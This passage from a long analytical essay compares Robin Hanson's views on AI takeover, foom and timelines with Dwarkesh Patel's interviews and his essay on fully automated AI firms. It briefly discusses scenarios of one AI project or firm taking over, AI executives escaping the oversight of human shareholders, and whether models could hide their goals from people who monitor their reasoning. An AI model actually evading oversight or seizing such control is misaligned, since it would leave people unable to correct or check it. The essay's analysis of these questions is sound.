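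Hanson's argument covers only a sudden takeover. Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to rule the Earth eventually and to have values unlike ours. Hanson finds this less alarming than most people do because human values have also changed enormously, and no generation has controlled its descendants for long.

### When human-level AI will arrive

These arguments don't determine when AI will arrive. It could be a century away and then arrive by foom, or it could arrive next year in a dozen companies at once. Hanson argued separately for a long wait, and by 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several.

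Hanson started in 2012 from what AI researchers said about progress in their own specialties. Experts asked how long human-level AI will take usually say forty or fifty years. Hanson distrusts that estimate, partly because they give roughly twice as long when asked when most people will lose their jobs. He would rather ask someone who has worked on one problem for twenty years how far the field has come in that time. If the answer is a tenth of the way, the rest will take 180 years at the same pace.

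The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that progress continues "at the same pace." If the pace doubled every five years, the remaining nine-tenths would take only about 23 years. Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts that past experience would stop being relevant if the tools, people and incentives changed a great deal, but he saw no sign of this in 2019. Demonstrations had also impressed people during the booms of the 1960s and 1990s.

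Hanson's views on lumpiness also affect when he thinks safety work should start. If human-level AI will arrive in one jump, with an average wait of two centuries, there might be a half-percent chance of it each year, starting next year. If it needs thousands of small advances, it can't come very early, and there is time to wait for concrete designs before working on their dangers. He compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

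Later he relied more on job data, extrapolating from how slowly machines were taking over human work. In a talk the University of Virginia announced as *Where Does Automation Win, in the Short Run and Very Long Run?*, he drew on two decades of data about which jobs are automated and what then happens to pay and employment. His growth forecasts depend on machines replacing workers, which these data measure more directly. But the data are a slow guide to what AI will soon be able to do, because a capable machine shows up in them only after firms have reorganized around it.

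Hanson has since revised his picture of the future, and AI is now less central to it. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that he used to expect a fast-growing, integrated world economy. By default, he now expects falling fertility to cause an economic decline and a pause in innovation, starting in about forty years and lasting several centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he explains that fewer people will produce fewer new ideas until subcultures with many children, such as the Amish, have repopulated the world. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing workers, but he thinks it is unlikely to arrive in time. On the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that civilization is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to a more adaptive successor.

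The new forecast therefore depends on the old one about timing. If AI needs a century of innovation at today's rate and innovation stops in forty years, AI will not arrive before the pause, but if it needs twenty years, the pause may never happen.

### The evidence from 2026

Hanson now looks badly wrong on timing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The tasks came from the company's own work, so the results are better evidence than the demonstrations Hanson discounts. The agents were still uneven, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. That unevenness fits his view of intelligence as a collection of partial tools, but such rapid improvement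 doesn't fit a wait of a century.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) compares eighteen months of predictions with what happened and finds that almost everyone expected too little. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and changed his mind within two months. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to find a broadly experienced researcher who thought human-level AI was close.

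Business adoption is moving more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. These figures bear on how soon AI will change the wider economy, where Hanson's caution holds up better, but they tell us little about when AI will match human ability or whether one project will get ahead. *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that organizations take decades to restructure around a new technology, even in software. Like Caplan, the economist Charles Jones expects bottlenecks, in his case the tasks that remain for humans. Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper on AI and the economy, suggests that growth might eventually exceed 5% a year. But the economist Anton Korinek warns that fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years,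 according to Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

There is less evidence about concentration. OpenAI's figures show AI helping to build AI, the loop Yudkowsky described, but they don't show how much faster the company's research is overall or whether it is pulling ahead of its competitors. Todd puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 100 billion dollars by July 2026. That is far more than forecasters expected, but it is about a thousandth of world output and is split between two rivals.

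It is also unclear whether abilities arrive in lumps. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) describes earlier findings by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech presents its own research as overturning that view. Even if METR is right, a few years is much longer than the weeks or hours of foom, and a surge that reaches every leading company's models at about the same time would not let any one of them take over the world.

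Hanson has the stronger argument about concentration so far, but foom starts with a project that is still small, so the current size of AI companies doesn't rule it out. Better evidence of foom would be a growing gap between the leading company and the next few as their AIs take over more of the research.

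## What Patel's later interviews and essays share with Hanson

Patel has returned to many of these questions since 2020. He has interviewed Yudkowsky about the danger from AI and Cowen about growth, and he has written an essay about companies run entirely by AIs. Much of this work overlaps with Hanson's, but little evidence suggests that Patel got the ideas from him. Where their ideas are most similar, Patel credits other people.

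### Mentions of Hanson

Patel knew of Hanson's work on ems early on. His page for the 2020 episode introduces Hanson as the author of *The Age of Em*, and ems came up again in August 2022, when he interviewed the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. The chapter list for that episode, *Joseph Carlsmith*, includes "Robin Hanson's EMs", which runs for two minutes and 23 seconds between sixteen minutes on utopia and about thirteen on the computing power needed to match a human brain. A later chapter compares self-indication with self-sampling, the two rules that are so important to the grabby aliens argument. Carlsmith has himself written about those rules and the brain's computing power, so only the chapter on ems points clearly to Hanson.

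Hanson comes up more often in Patel's three-hour interview from April 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who refer to him at least five times. The two had left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. (Patel is an investor.) Erdil begins by rejecting Hanson's way of predicting when AI will arrive, which is to extend the trend in automation so far. Because AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, this method puts full automation centuries away.

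Erdil and Besiroglu prefer to count major abilities, such as playing complex games or using language. They say AI has gained one about every three years, and each took roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. They think several abilities are still missing and that the world can afford only three or four more tenfold increases before the cost becomes a sizable share of world output. Erdil therefore expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat sooner. Patel thought this was too slow and pointed out that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. From one hour in April 2025, that trend would reach about seven working weeks by the beginning of 2030. After the progress of 2026, Erdil's date looks too cautious, though much less so than Hanson's.

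These references show that Erdil and Besiroglu know Hanson's work well. They also helped Patel develop his essay on AI firms, so some of Hanson's ideas may have reached him through them.

### AI firms and ems

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He published it on 31 January 2025, according to his *Essays* page, and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He never names Hanson, but he says he isn't writing about "emulations of existing humans". His workers are descended from today's language models and can do basically anything a person can. He thinks people pay too much attention to how smart each AI will be and too little to what AIs can do together because they are digital.

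The most obvious advantage is copying. Hanson expects employers to copy the best few workers in each field, and Patel imagines Google with a million AIs as good as its star engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer. A firm trains the original only once, so it can afford to do so very thoroughly. A billion dollars of training, spread over a million copies, comes to a thousand dollars each. The firm can also copy a whole team that works well together.

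In both accounts, the cost of a worker falls to roughly the cost of the computing. Hanson asks how this affects wages and savings, while Patel is more interested in management. In his example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can see only a small part of what his company does, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers, review every change to its code and answer every customer.

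Patel assumes that these copies will want what the company wants. That removes the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting employees with their own aims to serve the firm. Employers of ems would still have this problem because ems are copies of people, unless the employers edited them, as Scott Alexander expects. Patel thinks the problem will get worse at the top, where AI executives will know everything about the firm and its human shareholders will know almost nothing. This is close to what Hanson told a reader who thought humans would control the ems.

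The AIs in Patel's firm can also merge. A central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar", sends out specialized copies and then absorbs what they have learned, through summaries or by changing its own weights (the numbers that store what a model knows). Ems have no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows how to add one person's memories to another's brain. Two ems who had spent a year apart would have to tell each other about it. If merging works, an AI firm could be much more unified than a clan of ems. Patel's real-world example is Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. But Tesla is training one model on a lot of data, which is easier than combining models that have each learned something different.

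Patel explains why merging matters by quoting the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies innovate more when ideas spread easily among many minds. Hanson explains the rise of humans over chimpanzees in much the same way, but Patel had interviewed Henrich, so he didn't need to get the idea from Hanson.

AI firms can also spend far more on their most important decisions. Hanson's ems think more by running faster, and Patel suggests that Google might spend 100 billion dollars a year on computing for mega-Sundar, which could try out a thousand strategies in five minutes before deciding whether to buy eBay. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), an interview recorded while the essay was still a draft, Patel imagined paying a billion dollars for a million hours of an AI Pichai's time. A thousand dollars an hour may be cheap for a chief executive, but only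 if the millionth hour of thought still improves the plan. Erdil doubts that thinking alone can do so much. He borrows Hanson's distinction between "near" and "far" thinking, in which people see familiar things in detail and simplify distant ones. He uses it to argue that the world has too much detail for anyone to work out without observing it.

Patel expects routine work to be done by smaller models that are distilled, or trained to imitate a larger one. An AI plumber and an AI physicist would have different skills but share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up little space. Patel thinks a language model with 7 billion parameters already contains more knowledge about physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If human-level intelligence takes a trillion parameters, 7 billion is only 0.7% of that. These specialists are a little like Drexler's separate AI services,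 except that one company owns them all.

The essay is closest to the 2020 interview on evolution. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and drive out all the others. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that firms have variation and selection, two of the three things evolution needs, but lack accurate replication. According to the automated summary of the 2020 interview, Hanson had made a very similar point to him, that organizations have not been a unit of selection.

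Patel may have remembered this when he read Branwen, but the two explanations differ. Hanson says owners take the profits that could have founded similar firms. Branwen says a successful firm could spend all the money on new firms and still fail, because it can't reproduce the people and habits that made it good. Hanson's remedy is therefore legal, while Patel's is to use software workers. An AI firm might need both, because its owners could still choose to take dividends rather than fund new firms like it.

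### Whether one firm would take over

A firm that can copy any worker has less reason to buy from other firms, so Patel asks whether the first firm to automate everything would take over the whole economy. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work through the market is expensive. Firms grow when coordinating people inside them gets cheaper. Hanson used the same branch of economics to argue that AI systems will be limited in size, while Patel uses it to argue that firms will probably become much larger than they are now.

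Patel does see a limit, because he agrees with Branwen that a firm's internal plans need an outside test of success. Profits and losses provide that test today, and a company that absorbed all its competitors and suppliers would lose much of it. When he discussed central planning with Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave another reason for doubt, which is that AI will make planners more capable but will also make the economy more complicated to plan. Apple, with its present computers, could probably run the economy of ancient Uruk, but not today's world economy.

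On Clearer Thinking, Patel said he had no strong opinion about whether one firm would dominate, but he couldn't rule it out. He thought big firms would have an advantage because they could spread the cost of training over more copies. But he expected it to take at least many years to make an AI firm very efficient, since people took thousands of years to learn how to run large organizations. That delay would give competitors time to catch up. Patel's reasoning here is close to Hanson's view that big ideas need many small ones to make them work.

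Patel also thinks firms will depend more on private data once anyone can copy good workers. General Motors could run AIs as skilled as Tesla's engineers but still wouldn't have Tesla's driving records. In Hanson's terms, these records are know-how that doesn't leak. They could give one company a long lead in self-driving cars, but private data would also protect other companies in other industries, so it is a poor argument for a single winner.

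### Explosive growth

Patel interviewed Cowen at a conference in 2024 and released the conversation in January 2025. He began by asking why AI wouldn't make the economy grow by 20% a year or more. Cowen's first reason was cost disease. When one industry becomes more productive, it can pay higher wages, and slower industries have to match them to keep their workers. A barber's pay rises even though each haircut takes as long as before. Cowen estimated that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy and thought they would take about thirty years to adapt.

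Patel replied that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, so wages would not have to rise if AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen then argued more broadly that if intelligence becomes plentiful, growth depends more on whatever is still scarce, such as energy, regulatory approval and people's willingness to change. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although providing it doesn't require more intelligence.

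Patel also asked Cowen what he would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster and started talking about bottlenecks. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time. The reply was a good joke but a weak answer, because faster growth did eventually come. Hanson often argues the way Patel did here. In a talk called *The Age of Em*, he starts with a few years of the American economy, then widens the view to half a century of steady world growth, and then to several thousand years, in which the recent growth looks like a sudden change.

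Patel's other arguments were less like Hanson's. He said that China had grown by 10% a year for decades, and Cowen answered that it had started from about 200 dollars per person. Patel also cited Charles Jones, in whose model growth depends mainly on population, and asked what would happen if the world's workforce doubled overnight. Cowen doubted that growth would change noticeably, but he seemed to concede that population matters in the long run, since he agreed that a world with a tenth as many people could not have reached today's level of output.

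Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. After 35 years, that would make the economy about 19% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth of 20% a year over the same period would make the economy about 590 times its starting size.

Three months later Patel put Cowen's objections to Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect growth of about 30% a year once AI can replace workers. They agreed that bottlenecks exist, but said an economist who relies on one has to estimate how much of the economy it affects and how badly the rest needs it. People who lose their jobs to AI can also move into work that AI can't do yet, which eases the shortage there. Erdil thought regulation was the strongest objection, and said a 10% chance that it would prevent explosive growth was reasonable.

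Besiroglu also made a calculation much like Hanson's for ems. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and, by some estimates, performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If it could run equally good software, it might earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within a year and the owner could buy another. He concluded that the economy might double in about a year. But competition among copies would push down pay, as it does for ems, and at $10,000 a year the chip would take three years to pay for itself. Erdil and Besiroglu expect factories, energy and everything else to grow along with the AI workforce, which would keep wages from falling so quickly.

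Patel asked who would buy all the extra goods. A reader of his essay had raised a similar worry, that a company replacing its engineers also removes customers from the economy. Besiroglu answered that the average income worldwide is only about $10,000 a year, while some people happily spend millions, and that new products would create new wants. This is a good reason to think people would want more, but it doesn't explain how those who had lost their jobs would pay for it.

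It is hard to tell from these conversations how much of Hanson's growth theory Patel accepts. He argued for explosive growth when talking to Cowen and against it when talking to Erdil and Besiroglu. He also had other sources for the idea, including Carl Shulman, a researcher he greatly admires. The full title of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* lists an intelligence explosion and "robot doublings". Besiroglu recommended papers on long-run growth by Michael Kremer and David Roodman.

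### Self-improving AI

Patel interviewed Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023, the day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call for a halt to large AI training runs. Patel asked whether it would be better to wait for a more dangerous system, since a false alarm might make people ignore the next warning. Hanson had also advised waiting, telling AI Impacts in 2019 that "probably now isn't the right time" for work on AI risk. But he wanted researchers to have concrete designs to study, whereas Patel worried about losing public support.

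Patel's main argument against foom was that a human-level AI built like today's models couldn't improve itself much by editing a little code. It would need another training run costing a billion dollars or more, which people would be likely to notice. Hanson would probably like this argument, because it makes self-improvement depend on the same expensive inputs as other progress. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently smart AI would no longer need giant training runs, but he admitted that AI was staying near human level for longer than he had imagined.

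Most of Patel's other objections were about what goals AIs would have. He argued that models trained on human writing might end up with something like human psychology, and that people could monitor a model's reasoning because it writes one word at a time. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actor, who can play a character without becoming it. Hanson's argument depends more on whether one AI could get far ahead of the others.

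Patel later found an argument that does resemble Hanson's. On Clearer Thinking he described an article by Quintin Pope, which argues that humans advanced so suddenly because they became able to pass on what they had learned, where earlier humans had kept losing it. AI developers can already train each new model on all the old data, so AI won't get a similar jump. This uses Hanson's explanation of human success to argue against foom. Four months later Patel went through the same reasoning with Erdil and Besiroglu and then rejected it. He now thought AIs would make a jump this large when they learned to copy, merge and share knowledge as an AI firm would.

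Patel still didn't expect AI to match humans right away. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to Limitless Podcast. That August, *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025) discussed what models still lacked besides reasoning, and whether AI would replace human workers or make them more productive.

### The long view again

In the 2020 episode, Patel had suggested that people neglect the distant future because they can't predict it. In the April 2025 interview, Besiroglu used almost the same argument against him and attributed it to Hanson. Besiroglu asked what anyone in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, could have done to improve today's world. He thought people today were in an even worse position, because AI would bring much more change than the past five centuries did.

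Patel answered with the example of the British abolitionists of the 1700s, who persuaded their country that slavery was wrong. The British Empire then used its power to spread that norm. Erdil thought slavery would have ended anyway because industrial economies had less use for it, and pointed out that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied that a mature economy doesn't have to be a free one, and cited a historian who had told him that about 20% of people under Roman control were slaves. He was thinking of the trillions of digital minds that may exist one day, which he wants to protect from torture and forced labor.

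Erdil had also cited Hanson's view that much of what people fear about AI is simply fast change. Patel disagreed, saying AI could take the world in a very different direction than humans would have on their own. Besiroglu replied that human change also shifts power between people with different values. For example, people who care more about the future save more, so they gain influence over time. Hanson makes the same argument about long-lived funds and organizations, though Besiroglu didn't mention him here.

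Erdil and Besiroglu advised Patel to concentrate on the near future, where he could better predict the effects of his actions. They suggested giving today's AI systems good values and building institutions that can respond when problems appear. The abolitionists are a better example of this near-term focus than of Hanson's long view. They were trying to help people who were enslaved at the time, and many of them lived to see Parliament ban the British slave trade in 1807.
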